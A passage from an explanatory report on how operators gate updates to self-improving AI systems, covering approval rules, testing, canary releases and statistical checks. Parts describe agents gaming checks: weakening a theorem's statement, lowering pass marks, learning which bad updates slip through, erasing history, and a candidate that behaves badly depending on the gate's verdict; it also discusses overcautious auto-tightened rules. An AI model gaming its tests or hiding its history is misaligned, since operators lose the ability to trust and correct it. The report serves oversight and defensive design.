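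The operator needs to see how an update was produced and tested, as well as its new wording. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which covers self-improving robots, recommends a record that links each change to the model that generated it, the prompt or memory behind it, the exact code change, the versions of the data and the evaluator, the test results, and the decision. Such a record would show the head of support at the shop which thirty conversations the refund sentence came from.

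She can accept the candidate for testing, reject it or ask about it. *Baking it all in*, a video by the vendor PromptQL, describes a system that learns business definitions from its users. Administrators can approve a correction, decline it or go back to the person who submitted it with a question. Asking can be the best response when the correction is true only under conditions that the submitter took for granted.

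*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta developed and deployed to investigate faults in its computing infrastructure. The agent drafts updates to its own diagnostic procedures, and an update takes effect only after a replay, quality checks and approval by the procedure's owner. Meta leaves approval to the owners, who know the affected services, because a central team couldn't keep up with every service. Testing before review saves owners from reading updates that would fail anyway. It also means running a change that nobody has read, which matters little for a sentence of advice but more for a new tool that can delete files.

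Removing learned guidance is also an update. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) is a case study of one such system, which requires human review to retire learned guidance as well as to adopt it. Without that requirement, a proposer could delete a safety rule during routine cleanup.

### Testing offline

Lonkar requires the operator to freeze the candidate before drawing the test cases for this gate, to use cases that played no part in building it, and to fix the measures and tolerated losses beforehand. A high task score can't make up for breaking an absolute requirement, such as a rule about which tools the candidate may use.

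The possible decisions are to accept, reject or defer. In *When Validation Stops Learning*, the gate defers automatically if there is no budget to run a required check. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a platform that similarly blocks release when a test fails to run. The platform also records a refusal to decide as a separate outcome, so that nobody later mistakes it for a finding that the update was worse.

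The Argonne team tested its new instructions on 288 questions from real traffic with two models, and compared the results with a fresh run of the unchanged version. Follow-up questions fell from 128 to 101 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 68 to 37 with GPT-5.6. But the assistant also failed more often to ask which computer the user meant when it needed that information. These failures rose from 4 to 9 with Claude and from 17 to 24 with GPT-5.6.

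The change would have passed a gate that counted only unnecessary questions. Jiang and colleagues report roughly four beneficial changes for every harmful one, but they leave the release decision to experts because an answer about the wrong machine may be worse for a researcher than several needless questions. They also note that questions outside the target group changed, so part of the effect may come from editing the prompt at all rather than from the particular instruction.

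The facility does reject candidates. Of twelve proposed changes to the diagnostic rules, the team accepted three.

### Limited release and full release

The fourth gate exposes the candidate to real traffic. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends two methods. In a shadow release, the candidate receives copies of real requests but users see only the current version's answers. In a canary release, a small share of users get the candidate's answers. The operator compares both versions and can widen the release, hold it or withdraw the candidate.

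At this stage, the record must show which version answered each request. Zhou and colleagues point out that the operator can't otherwise tell whether a later failure came from the update.

A canary release affects some people before the full release. In AgentField's *Agents that ship themselves*, a vendor's tutorial, a person approves a new prompt before it replaces the old one, but only after the new prompt has served a small share of real traffic. An operator who wants to approve an update before it affects anyone needs a separate decision to start the canary. For robots, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* also requires trial limits and a way to stop before an update is admitted, because rolling back the update cannot repair an object the robot has crushed.

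The fifth gate makes the candidate the new current version. At Argonne, a service account, which is a login for software, submits a new documentation page as a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into shared files. The account lacks permission to merge the request, and the people listed in a file called CODEOWNERS must approve it. Merging would then trigger a rebuild of the search index, and the assistant could retrieve the new page. The repository keeps the change, the approval and the earlier version.

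When Jiang and colleagues wrote, no approved knowledge change had yet reached the assistant's live documents, so nobody had tested the full loop in production. The closest test was an offline trial of a page about AI coding assistants that the content's owner had approved. When the team gave the model this page directly, a score for how many of the relevant facts its answers used rose from 0.070 to 0.202. An unrelated page of the same size gave 0.060. The gain in production would probably be smaller because the assistant would first have to find the page, and finding pages is its main weakness. Of the facts missing from what it had retrieved, 76% were already in the documentation.

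### What happens if the operator does nothing

A gate also needs a rule for when nobody responds. Suppose the shop's overnight process drafts its refund sentence just as the head of support leaves for two weeks with nobody covering for her. The outcome depends on which of four rules of authority the shop has adopted.

| Rule | When a change takes effect | After two weeks of silence |
|---|---|---|
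| Approval before any effect | When she approves it | The old instructions still apply |
| Automatic effect with a period for veto | At once | The refund sentence has been live throughout, and stays if customers' ratings rise enough |
| Automatic tightening, human approval for loosening | Stricter rules after passing tests; looser ones when she approves | The refund sentence is still waiting, but any stricter rules drafted since then may apply |
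| Automated acceptance | When it passes the tests | The refund sentence applies if it passed |

AskALCF, Diviner and PromptQL require approval before an update has any effect. If nobody responds, a bad update isn't installed, but known faults also stay in place. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* warns that strong gates delay useful updates. It suggests strict rules for tools with serious consequences and looser ones for assistants that can only read.

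*Instruction-Level Weight Shaping* (Costa, 2025) describes a veto system Costa built as a support engineer at Adobe. After each session, a model reviews the conversation and edits the assistant's instructions. In one session, the assistant blamed scheduled jobs for heavy memory use in a part of the server that only handles web traffic. Costa corrected it, and the system added the correction to the assistant's instructions. In a fresh session, the assistant found the cause immediately.

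An edit takes effect at once, and the system compares user ratings before and after. It keeps the edit if the average rises by at least 0.05 of a star on a five-star scale and a statistical test suggests that the rise isn't chance. Otherwise it tries one repair and then restores the earlier version. Administrators can also veto an accepted edit within a set period. If they do nothing, the system relies on the ratings alone, so it would keep an overgenerous refund rule that users rated highly. Once enough accepted edits have built up, the system also trains them into the model's weights, so an edit that nobody vetoed can become much harder to find and remove.

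Over about 300 sessions, the system made 80 updates, and early on Costa rolled back about a quarter of its edits. He used the tool every day, so an administrator watching a dashboard might notice fewer bad edits than he did. In his first month with the system, he resolved 120 support tickets working only mornings, compared with his usual 50 in a full-time month. But he measured his own output, and his baseline was working without any AI, so these figures can't show how much the edits or the veto contributed.

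*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) describes software that gives each action an agent proposes a risk score, then allows the action, sends a notice or blocks it depending on the score. The system can propose changes to these rules, but a fixed program, rather than the proposer, determines whether a change makes them stricter or looser. A stricter rule can take effect automatically after passing tests, while a person must always merge a looser one. The system also closes any proposal whose measured effect differs from the predicted one.

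In Soni's demonstration, the system lowered the score that triggers a notice from 0.80 to 0.59, so riskier-looking actions drew attention sooner. Soni is the sole author and reports results from his own tests, which he acknowledges is a basic limitation. His later work adds a loop that improves the system's abilities. The loop accepts a change after a verified gain and a security test. He describes no human step, so acceptance in this loop is automated.

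In *Exo*, Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that rewrites its own harness while it works. A separate program called a guardian decides whether a new version takes effect. By default it checks only that the code builds, so every version that builds can go live without human approval. On a set of everyday app tasks, the agent passed 96.9% of the test tasks, the same as a version that couldn't edit its harness, and cut the model cost per task from $0.359 to $0.141. The experiments measured correctness, cost and speed, but not whether the agent still refused harmful requests. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that a successful build doesn't guarantee a correct or improved agent, and they suggest human approval as future work.

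Shopify's loop for updating its GraphQL agent, which answers merchants' questions about their shops, involves people more, though not necessarily at release. People define what a good answer is, score sample conversations and use those scores to calibrate an AI judge. An agent then edits the prompts, tools and code, and automatically keeps each edit that raises the judge's score. A separate process retrains the model daily on repaired conversations, with human annotators correcting those that the AI reviewers couldn't fix. Shopify doesn't say whether a person approves each new version before merchants get it.

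That standard can fail without anyone noticing, so Shopify also recommends testing the judge by deliberately making one behaviour worse and confirming that the matching score falls. The platform in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* does not accept a change automatically if nobody has measured how good the test is, or if the old version is no longer available.

None of these studies compares the four rules on the same updates. The closest evidence compares automated gates with no gate, and it conflicts. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* cites a simulated robot agent that got worse within a few rounds when it accepted every revision. When a revision had to beat the current version to be accepted, success on unseen tasks rose from 51% to 67%. But in a simpler pushing task, always adopting one kind of update produced better learning than either of two gates. An overly cautious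 gate can be worse than none when most candidates are good, but an operator usually won't know in advance whether they are.

### Whether tightening is always safe

Soni argues that automatic tightening is safe because an unattended system can then "only converge toward caution". But a more cautious system can also do harm. For example, a bank's assistant that blocks all account changes after a fraud scare will also refuse to freeze a stolen card.

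The Argonne results show a milder form of the same problem. Needless follow-up questions were the largest group of failures that the team traced to the assistant's instructions. A system that tightened automatically might keep adding reasons to ask, because asking looks cautious. Mao and colleagues' strictest checks on saved skills had a similar drawback, since the agent also completed fewer harmless tasks.

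Caution does less harm when a capable person can take over. Ghosh and colleagues note that if Diviner reaches no conclusion, the engineer keeps investigating, whereas a plausible wrong answer can send her in the wrong direction. Even then, an assistant that almost never reached a conclusion could hardly help. Incidents where engineers had Diviner's help took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation than comparison incidents, though the comparison was observational, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

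Soni's system has some protection against excessive caution. One of its tests checks that a new setting catches more problems without raising more false alarms, and the false-alarm rate stayed at zero on three sets of recorded cases. The safety of the change then depends on this test rather than on the direction of the change. The test covers only recorded cases, so a setting that blocks all account changes will pass if those cases include no customer with a stolen card.

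The approval rule also makes mistaken restrictions hard to undo, because the system can adopt stricter rules automatically but needs a person to approve each correction. An operator who is away or busy will come back to a more restrictive system and a queue of requests to relax it. She could limit this by also testing stricter rules on legitimate requests, and by having automatically adopted rules expire unless she confirms them.

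### Keeping the proposer away from the tests, the rule and the record

All four rules fail if the proposer can change what the operator relies on. The clearest evidence concerns tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), AI models wrote programs that play Atari games, along with tests for those programs, and revised both over ten rounds. In Pong, six of the seven models ended with a score of −21, slightly worse than random play, but scored between 0.83 and 1.00 out of 1 on their own tests.

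The models didn't have to cheat for this to happen. A model that misunderstands a game can write the same misunderstanding into the program and its tests. Guo and colleagues express the limit as

α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋),

where α is the chance of false rejection and β the chance of false acceptance. P₊ describes what the agent's own evidence looks like when a candidate is at least as good as the current version, and P₋ what it looks like when the candidate is worse. TV measures how far apart the two are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, however cleverly anyone uses the evidence. Only information from outside can improve on this.

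Guo and colleagues therefore compared each candidate with the current version on a hidden test and told the agent only whether the candidate had passed. On the game Breakout, this improved the final scores of all six models they tried. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 7.9 to 30.0, close to the human score of 30.5, and GPT-5.5 rose from 7.4 to 15.2. When they let the agent see its scores on the hidden test, GPT-5.5 fell to 8.3, though DeepSeek-V4-Flash did equally well either way. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only three runs per condition and the results differed widely between runs. Still, the results are a reason to stop the proposer from reading the tests as well as from editing them.

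The approval rule needs the same protection, because a proposer that can lower the pass mark can get an update approved without improving anything. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for agents that extend themselves, gives a mathematical example in which an agent that has to prove a theorem can succeed by weakening the statement or adding an assumption. Soni deals with this by limiting what a proposal can express. A proposal can change a threshold or a blocked category, but the format can't refer to the tests or to the program that judges proposals.

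The operator uses the record to find the source of a failure and to choose a version to restore. If an agent can edit its history, it can erase the evidence of a bad update, even by accident while tidying its files. Exo keeps history in a store that the agent can read and add to but can't rewrite. Soni stores in each entry a digital fingerprint of the one before, so an old entry that has been changed no longer matches the fingerprint in the next entry.

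Permissions enforce all of this more reliably than instructions to the model. The proposer's account should be able only to create a candidate and open a request. Another account should run the tests, and the proposer should have no access to the hidden cases. Only named people should be able to merge changes or edit the approval rule. Argonne's service account follows this pattern for merging. The list of approvers also needs protection, because an account that can edit the list can add itself.

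*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) divides the work more finely. One model diagnoses failures but can't write the fix. Another drafts the fix but has no tools or access to the tests and can't apply the fix. A third grades the draft. A single coordinating agent runs the tests and applies approved changes, which gives engineers one place to enforce fixed checks. This also gives the agent a lot of power, so the checks on it have to be stored where it can't edit them.

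A sound design doesn't help if the installed version has looser permissions. Krentsel and colleagues warn that Exo's development configuration leaves so much open to editing that it doesn't enforce the protections they describe. An operator should therefore log in with the proposer's account and confirm that attempts to change a test, the approval rule and an old log entry all fail.

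## Testing a single candidate update

Protecting the tests from the proposer doesn't settle what they should measure or how good a result has to be. The operator can only estimate how a candidate would do on future cases, because she has results from a limited number of test cases, the candidate's answers vary from run to run, and the checks that score them make mistakes.

### What the operator needs to know

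The head of support at the online shop, who is the deploying organisation's operator, has to decide on the refund sentence. She needs to know how much it improves the target task, such as how many more damage claims end well. She also needs to know whether it worsens protected tasks, such as spotting fraudulent claims, where performance should not drop. *HarnessEvolve* (2026), which describes an agent that revises its own harness, combines the two in one rule. A candidate must raise accuracy on the current batch of tasks by a set margin without lowering accuracy on any recent batch by more than a set tolerance.

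Fresh test cases matter when measuring an update's gain. If a proposer drafts several candidates and submits the highest scorer, that score usually reflects luck as well as quality. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* reports an experiment with an airline-booking agent in which the winning candidate scored 0.20 lower (on a scale from 0 to 1) on new tasks than on the tasks used to choose it. The drop could be due to chance, since there were only 20 new tasks, and a second experiment on retail tasks did not show one.

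Testing on separate cases can also show when learning has gone too far. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) describes an agent that writes scripts for chip-design software and keeps notes on what it learns. Two accepted rounds of notes raised its success rate on a final test from 66.0% to 80.0%. The gate rejected a third round because of its results on a different set of tasks. That round scored 75.5% on the final test, so the rejection looks right.

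The operator also needs a list of what nobody tested. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that repairs small programs from nine families of problems. After each round, a model drafts a short instruction for the agent, and a gate tests it on new problems from the same family and from any earlier ones. In each of eight runs, the gate accepted the first instruction, which dealt with boundary conditions, and hidden tests confirmed that it worked on boundary problems. But the agent then followed it on every family, and its overall score fell in six of the eight runs. The score on boundary problems rose by 0.398 on average, while the score on another family fell by 0.461. The gate couldn't have detected the losses because there were no earlier families to test at that point.

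The researchers then applied the same eight instructions only to boundary problems. None lowered the overall score, and average performance across the runs rose from 0.713 to 0.816, compared with 0.775 for an agent that never updated. An operator who knows which cases nobody has tested can limit an update's scope in the same way.

### How much a score moves when nothing has changed

Language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a score can rise without any real improvement. The team that runs the Argonne support assistant measures this variation with *null edits*, which are either changes that shouldn't affect anything or fresh runs of the current version.

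Jiang and colleagues made a neutral edit to the program that diagnoses the assistant's failures. The diagnosis changed on 9 of 171 turns in one trial and on 11 in another. Only two turns changed both times, so the team couldn't fix the problem by dropping a few unstable cases. Two of the three real edits the team accepted raised agreement with experts by only three turns each, fewer than the neutral edit had changed. A total score would be weak evidence for gains that small, so the team also checks whether the turns it named in advance improved and the control turns stayed the same.

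The assistant's own answers varied more, and roughly a quarter of them changed when the team reran it with the same instructions. In one rerun, the result switched on 27 of 188 turns, but the overall rate moved by only 1.6 percentage points because most of the switches cancelled out. Jiang and colleagues therefore expect a real effect to exceed both the change in the rate and the number of switches.

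Null edits also correct for a bias in how people choose test questions. Teams tend to pick questions on which the system has just failed, and some of those failures were bad luck that won't recur in a second run. In the test of new instructions described earlier, the total for Claude was 145 follow-up questions in the original run, 128 in a rerun without the update, and 101 with the new instructions. The team compared the 101 with the rerun. Comparing it with the original run would have suggested a drop of 44, but 17 of those questions disappeared without any update. For GPT-5.6, the original run and the rerun gave 69 and 68, so the correction hardly mattered, but nobody could have known that without the rerun.

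Jiang and colleagues say they would also need a placebo, an edit of the same kind without the intended instruction, to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of editing the prompt at all.

An update can also change many task outcomes while barely moving the average. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, rerunning the unchanged airline agent changed the outcome of 8% of tasks. Three approved prompt changes, tried one at a time on 50 tasks, changed 24%, 24% and 28% of outcomes. Across the three, 18 results improved and 20 got worse, so the average barely moved. An operator who saw only the average would conclude that the updates did almost nothing, so she should also see which outcomes changed and whether each got better or worse.

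### Accept, reject or defer

Because test results are uncertain, the operator should see a range for each difference as well as a single number. Let L be the lower end of the range for the candidate's success rate minus the current version's, and U the upper end. Before the test she sets a requirement q for each task. It might be a gain of at least 5 percentage points on the target task and a loss of no more than 5 points on each protected task. *When Validation Stops Learning* then decides as follows:

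- accept if L ≥ q on every task;
- reject if U < q on any task;
- defer otherwise.

Suppose the refund sentence raises the share of well-handled damage claims by 12 points, with a range from 6 to 18. That meets the requirement. But it does 2 points worse on fraudulent claims, with a range from −9 to +5. The true loss could be more or less than the 5 points she tolerates, so she defers the decision and tests more fraudulent claims. She accepts the update if the range narrows to between −4 and 0, and rejects it if the range narrows to between −12 and −6.

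Deferring an update doesn't always lower accuracy much. *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* (Xu, 2026) compares rules for when an agent should rewrite its prompt if 10% of its feedback is false. In a guessing game whose hidden rule reverses from time to time, rewriting after every reported error gave 90.2% accuracy with about 20 calls to the editing model. Waiting for errors to accumulate gave 89.7% with about 10 calls. The games were simple and each result averages only five runs, so this is weak evidence about real assistants.

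### Why one check needs 4,229 pairs and another needs 117

The operator can defer a decision forever if her test requires more evidence than she can collect. *When Validation Stops Learning* calculates how much evidence two standard statistical methods need to show that an update has not harmed an old skill.

In both methods, the tester runs the candidate and a stored version from the same starting situation and records each pair as a win (+1) if only the candidate succeeds, a loss (−1) if only the stored version does, and 0 if the results agree. In the paper's example, the operator makes three comparisons, one on a new task and two on old ones. She tolerates a drop of 5 percentage points on an old task and a 5% chance of ever accepting an update that breaks her requirements. Part of that 5% has to cover later updates, which leaves about 3% for the first. Now suppose the update hasn't affected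 an old skill, so every pair on that skill gives 0.

The first method relies on an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. It puts a margin r on either side of the average difference:

r = √(2 · ln(2m/α) / n),

where m is the number of comparisons, α the error allowed for this update and n the number of pairs per comparison. The average here is 0, so the operator can accept only if r is at most 0.05. With m = 3 and α = 0.0304, that takes 4,229 pairs per comparison. Each pair needs two runs, so three comparisons take 25,374 runs.

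The second method, a paired-binomial check, counts wins and losses separately and works out how common each could be. If the update really caused losses in 5% of cases, the chance of seeing none in n pairs would be 0.95ⁿ. The operator accepts the update once that chance is small enough. The method splits the allowance of 0.0304 over four limits for each of the three comparisons, or about 0.0025 per limit. 0.95ⁿ falls to that level at n = 117, so the three comparisons take 702 runs.

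The difference arises because Hoeffding's margin uses only the fact that every result lies between −1 and +1, so it is equally wide whether the two versions always agree or half the pairs are wins and half are losses. The average is hard to estimate precisely in the second case, and the operator must collect enough data for that case even if she has never seen a disagreement. The paired-binomial check takes account of how rare disagreements are, and its advantage grows as the tolerated loss shrinks. Lowering the tolerated loss to 2.5 points roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed for the Hoeffding check but only roughly doubles the number needed for the paired-binomial check.

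117 pairs are enough only when the two versions never disagree on the old skill. An update to weights that serve many tasks could cause frequent disagreements in both directions, and the check would then need more pairs. Proving a gain on the new task can also take more than 117 pairs. The pairs also have to be independent, so thirty nearly identical complaints about one courier would count as far fewer than thirty pairs.

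### What caution cost in a simulated robot

*When Validation Stops Learning* also tests these gates in a purpose-built simulator. A simulated robot pushes an object once and succeeds if it stops close enough to a target. The ten tasks differ in how easily the object moves. The robot starts with two tasks and meets the other eight one at a time. For each new task, the simulator provides four candidate updates. One of the four leaves the old tasks unchanged by design, which suits the paired-binomial check. The simulator has no camera images or realistic contact, so its percentages can't predict how a gate would perform on a real robot or a support assistant.

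The main measure is the missed-opportunity rate introduced earlier, which counts rounds rather than candidates because the gate can adopt only one candidate per round. If all four candidates are good and the gate adopts one, that round is not a miss, but counting candidates would give a miss rate of 75%. A deferral counts as a miss if a good candidate was available.

The table shows the results over 32 series of eight updates, with up to 2,000 test runs for each update.

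| Rule | Rounds with an update | Missed opportunities | Final success on all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Train on the new task only, no gate | 100% | 99.4% | 28.1% |
| Replay, no gate | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Hoeffding gate | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Paired-binomial gate | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% |

The Hoeffding gate never accepted an update, so the robot learned nothing. The paired-binomial gate accepted no update that broke the requirements, and it almost doubled final success. But it did far worse than replay, which trains on the new task along with stored examples of old tasks and adopts the result unchecked.

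The paper's formulas explain why the paired-binomial gate stopped at 37.1%. Each accepted task adds a skill to protect, so the same 2,000 runs provide fewer pairs per skill, while the number of pairs needed goes up. At the third update, the budget allows 200 pairs per comparison, and an unchanged skill needs 170. At the fourth, the budget allows only 166, and an unchanged skill needs 185. The gate can therefore accept at most three of the eight updates (37.5%), however good the others are. In a separate test where every gate judged the same series of updates, a larger budget of 20,000 runs per update let the paired-binomial gate accept 229 of 256, while the Hoeffding gate still accepted none.

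Replay did so well without a gate because only 15 of its 256 updates broke the requirements. All 15 failed because they improved the new task too little, and none damaged an old skill. When the robot trained on the new task alone, 255 updates broke the requirements, and it forgot most of what it had learned. The quality of the method that proposes updates matters at least as much here as the quality of the gate.

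### When a gate does more good than harm

Cheng and colleagues express this dependence in an inequality. Let p be the share of good candidates, a and b the shares of good and bad candidates that the gate accepts, G the average gain from a good update and L the average loss from a bad one. Accepted updates improve the system on average when

p·a·G > (1 − p)·b·L.

Suppose 20 of every 100 candidate updates are good, and the gate accepts 80% of the good ones. Each good update adds 1 point and each bad one subtracts 3. The 16 good updates the gate accepts add 16 points. If it also accepts 10% of the 80 bad ones, those 8 subtract 24 points, and the system ends up 8 points worse than if the operator had refused everything. If it accepts only 5% of them, those 4 subtract 12 points, and the system ends up 4 points better. The gate breaks even when it accepts about 6.7% of the bad updates.

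The gate that accepts 10% of bad updates is still much better than no gate, because accepting all 100 candidates would leave the system 220 points worse. So an operator should compare a gate with two alternatives, refusing everything and accepting everything. It beats accepting everything when the harm it prevents exceeds the gains it refuses:

(1 − p)·(1 − b)·L > p·(1 − a)·G.

In the pushing simulator, updates made with replay did almost no harm, so the left side was close to zero. Even stopping every bad update couldn't make up for the missed gains.

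L also determines how strict a gate should be. Cheng and colleagues ran a strict gate and a looser one over 27 series of program repairs, with each instruction limited to its own family of problems. The strict gate accepted 63 updates, and none lowered the next score. The looser gate accepted 287, and 11 of them lowered the next score, but its final test score was higher (0.953 against 0.862). Limiting each instruction to one family had kept the losses small. When the agent applied every instruction to all problems, 71 of the looser gate's 151 accepted updates lowered the next score, and the agent's average performance (0.744) fell below that of an agent that never updated (0.793). A narrow scope can therefore make it reasonable to accept more updates. It would be a weaker reason for leniency where one bad update could do serious harm, such as in an assistant that gives medical advice.

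The hardest number to obtain is b, because the operator needs known bad cases to measure it. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* measured something similar for single conversations with the airline agent. An AI judge passed 10% of the conversations that had failed and rejected 21% of those that had succeeded. A check that compared the agent's actions with a reference list passed 21% of failures and rejected 12% of successes. All four of the judge's false passes came from one task that the agent had attempted four times, so its true rate of false passes could be as high as about 37%. Showing that a check passes at most 5% of failures would take about 59 separate failed tasks with no mistakes on any of them (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05), and few operators will have that many known bad updates.

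Finding out whether a check works at all is easier. Before training a model, the same company used an AI judge to score whether the examples were varied enough or came too often from a single source. In one set-up the judge gave a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, however lopsided the examples were, and the system reported no error. The researchers found the fault by removing the information about imbalance from the judge's input and seeing that the score stayed the same. After they replaced the vague instruction with a numerical limit, the judge gave lopsided sets a low enough score in 30 of 30 runs, up from 0 of 30.

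The value of b does not stay fixed either. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training models with automatic checks, concludes that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often it errs than on whether the learner can find and reproduce those errors. The evidence is strong only in a narrow set of settings. But if a proposer learns which bad updates get through, it can submit more of them, and earlier measurements of b will be too low.

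### When a second check adds nothing

One way to lower b is to require two checks. If each passes 10% of bad updates and their errors are independent, 1% pass both (0.1 × 0.1). If their errors are identical, 10% still pass. In the example above, independent errors would cut the loss from bad updates from 24 points to 2.4, while identical errors would leave it at 24. The second check may also reject some good updates, so the operator should measure its effect on a too.

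Real checks fall between these extremes. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) compared AI models that re-grade an agent's work and found a correlation of 0.69 between the errors of the two strongest, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together exactly. Averaging the two models' scores removes some random variation but keeps the mistakes they share. The person at the gate may make some of the same mistakes if she relies on the same evidence.

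A second check helps only if it catches bad updates that the first one misses, and a low correlation between their errors doesn't guarantee that. Cheng and colleagues compared tests that the agent could see with private tests. Over 479 comparisons, the visible tests approved 209 proposals that brought no improvement, most of them harmful, while the private tests approved only 12. The correlation between their errors was 0.164. Yet requiring a proposal to pass both changed no decision compared with using the private tests alone, because the visible tests had also approved all 12.

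Checks from different sources may make different kinds of errors. *Veritas* (2026) found that on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, AI-written checks mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the official checks more often accepted wrong ones. Requiring solutions to pass both would probably let through fewer bad ones, but would also reject the correct solutions that the AI-written checks reject.

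The rule for combining results from repeated checks also affects how often a bad candidate passes. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a check that is wrong a quarter of the time and is run three times with independent errors. A bad candidate passes about 16% of the time if the majority decides, and about 58% of the time if one pass out of three is enough. An operator can create the second rule by accident if she lets a proposer resubmit a rejected candidate unchanged until it passes.

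### Four kinds of gate in a simulated credit pipeline

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) compared gates on a task closer to office work. It simulates a lender screening the owners of businesses it deals with. A program flags an alert for review if, for example, the press has linked an owner to wrongdoing and that owner holds at least 25% of the business. Partway through, the regulator reinterprets the rule so that fewer cases need a flag. The old program now raises many false alarms, and an automatic search proposes changes to it. The lender is the deploying organisation, but the simulated gate accepts changes without a person's approval.

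The full gate uses past cases to check a candidate in two ways. The candidate must clearly reduce the type of error that prompted it, and it must fail on no more than 0.5% of the cases that the current version handles correctly. The "no gate" comparison still applies one crude test, which accepts a change if it makes fewer visible errors in recent cases. The count in each of the three rows below covers 90 runs, and a change is "harmful" if it increased errors on a separate set of past cases.

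| Gate | Candidates | Accepted | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No gate": fewer visible errors only | 5,353 | 550 | 309 |
| Both checks, past cases labelled under the new rule | 7,449 | 144 | 0 |
| Both checks, labels from the old rule | 8,490 | 0 | 0 |

More than half of the changes accepted without the gate were harmful because the program could cut its visible errors by flagging fewer people. Analysts review every flag, so they find all false alarms, but they audit only 5% of the cases the program clears and rarely find a missed flag. In one set of runs, false alarms fell to the level of a correct program while the share of missed flags rose to 79.7%.

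Akhtyamov did not test either check alone, but the rejections show what each contributed. The full gate rejected 5,640 candidates for lack of a clear gain. Another 1,665 passed that check, and only the check for new errors stopped them. One of these would no longer have treated a formal designation as a reason to flag an owner. It would have removed 287 false alarms and added only 4, but it would also have mishandled 864 of the 6,696 cases that the current version handled correctly.

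The gate with old labels rejected every candidate, including the exactly correct program 470 times. The old labels still marked every case that no longer needed a flag as needing one, so each correct repair looked like a new error. Before the gate could work, someone at the lender would have to write the new interpretation as a rule and use it to relabel the past cases. A mistake in that rule would affect every later decision.

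Random label errors may do much less damage. *FlowEvo* (2026) randomly reversed 20% of the pass and fail labels that an agent used to decide which household-task skills to add. The agent's success rate fell by 1.7 percentage points from 85.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Random errors don't all bias decisions in the same direction, and this agent also had a later check that removed harmful skills.

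The finding of no harmful updates under the full gate is weaker than it looks. The cases used to audit the accepted changes came from the same stream as those used to select them and were labeled by the same rule, so a change that passed on one set would nearly always pass on the other. The simulation also used no language model, and the possible changes always included the right one.

The full gate also made false rejections. For the largest structural change in the rule, it failed to adopt the correct program in five of ten runs, because the program altered so many results that the simulation's random errors alone pushed it over the 0.5% limit. Doubling the limit to 1% let all ten runs recover. No harmful change got through at either limit, so the experiment can't show how much protection is lost by raising it. Akhtyamov suggests adjusting the limit to the noise expected on the cases that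 a candidate changes. Null edits are one way to estimate that noise.

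## Why a series of approved updates can still make a system worse

A system can get worse with every update its gate accepts, even if the gate applies its test correctly each time, as Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. This is an extreme case of *drift*, a gradual change in behaviour over many updates, each of which may look acceptable alone.

### How a score can rise while a system gets worse

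The proof of Proposition 2 works for any even number of tasks. In an example with four tasks, the test allows one minute for each. The original system solves all four but takes slightly more than a minute on each, so it scores 0. The first update makes the system solve task 1 at once but get task 4 wrong. The second makes it solve task 2 at once but get task 3 wrong.

| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Test score | Tasks solved |
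|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | right, slow | right, slow | right, slow | right, slow | 0 | 4 |
| After update 1 | right, fast | right, slow | right, slow | wrong | 1 | 3 |
| After update 2 | right, fast | right, fast | wrong | wrong | 2 | 2 |

The gate accepts both updates because the score rises from 0 to 1 and then to 2, but the number of tasks the system can solve falls from 4 to 2. The test gives no credit for a slow correct answer, so replacing one with a wrong answer leaves the score unchanged.

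The decline happens without any cheating by the system, even if the proposer has no information about the gate. The example is artificial, so it shows that such a decline is possible but not how often it happens. The loss matters only if users would have waited for the slow answers. If they give up after a minute, the test measures what they care about and the system has improved.

Other tests that stop early have the same weakness. If the online shop judges each damage claim after a week, it won't count disputes that customers open with their banks in week five. An update that closes claims faster but causes more disputes could then pass the test.

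Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short test for each update and occasionally running a longer one. With two minutes per task, the three versions above would score 4, 3 and 2, making the loss obvious. To make this comparison, the operator needs to have kept the original version or its results on the longer test. If she runs the longer test only after both updates, she also has to find out which one caused the loss, and an update can be hard to undo once others build on it. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast losses could grow if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests, which is a reason to make the schedule unpredictable.

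### Why an automated gate can't be right about every update

Theorem 1 in the same paper shows that no amount of automated testing can remove both kinds of error in general. Suppose a gate is claimed to make no false acceptances or false rejections. Someone could write a candidate that runs the gate's program on itself, then behaves badly if the result is acceptance and well if it is rejection, so the gate is wrong either way. The candidate needs a full description of itself to do this, and the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved that such programs always exist.

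The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The gate is a computer program that always finishes and gives a decision.
- Candidates can be any program, can run for any length of time, and can make their behaviour depend on the gate's decision.
- A candidate's quality depends only on what it does, and some possible behaviour is better than other behaviour.
- The gate has to be right about every possible pair of current version and candidate.

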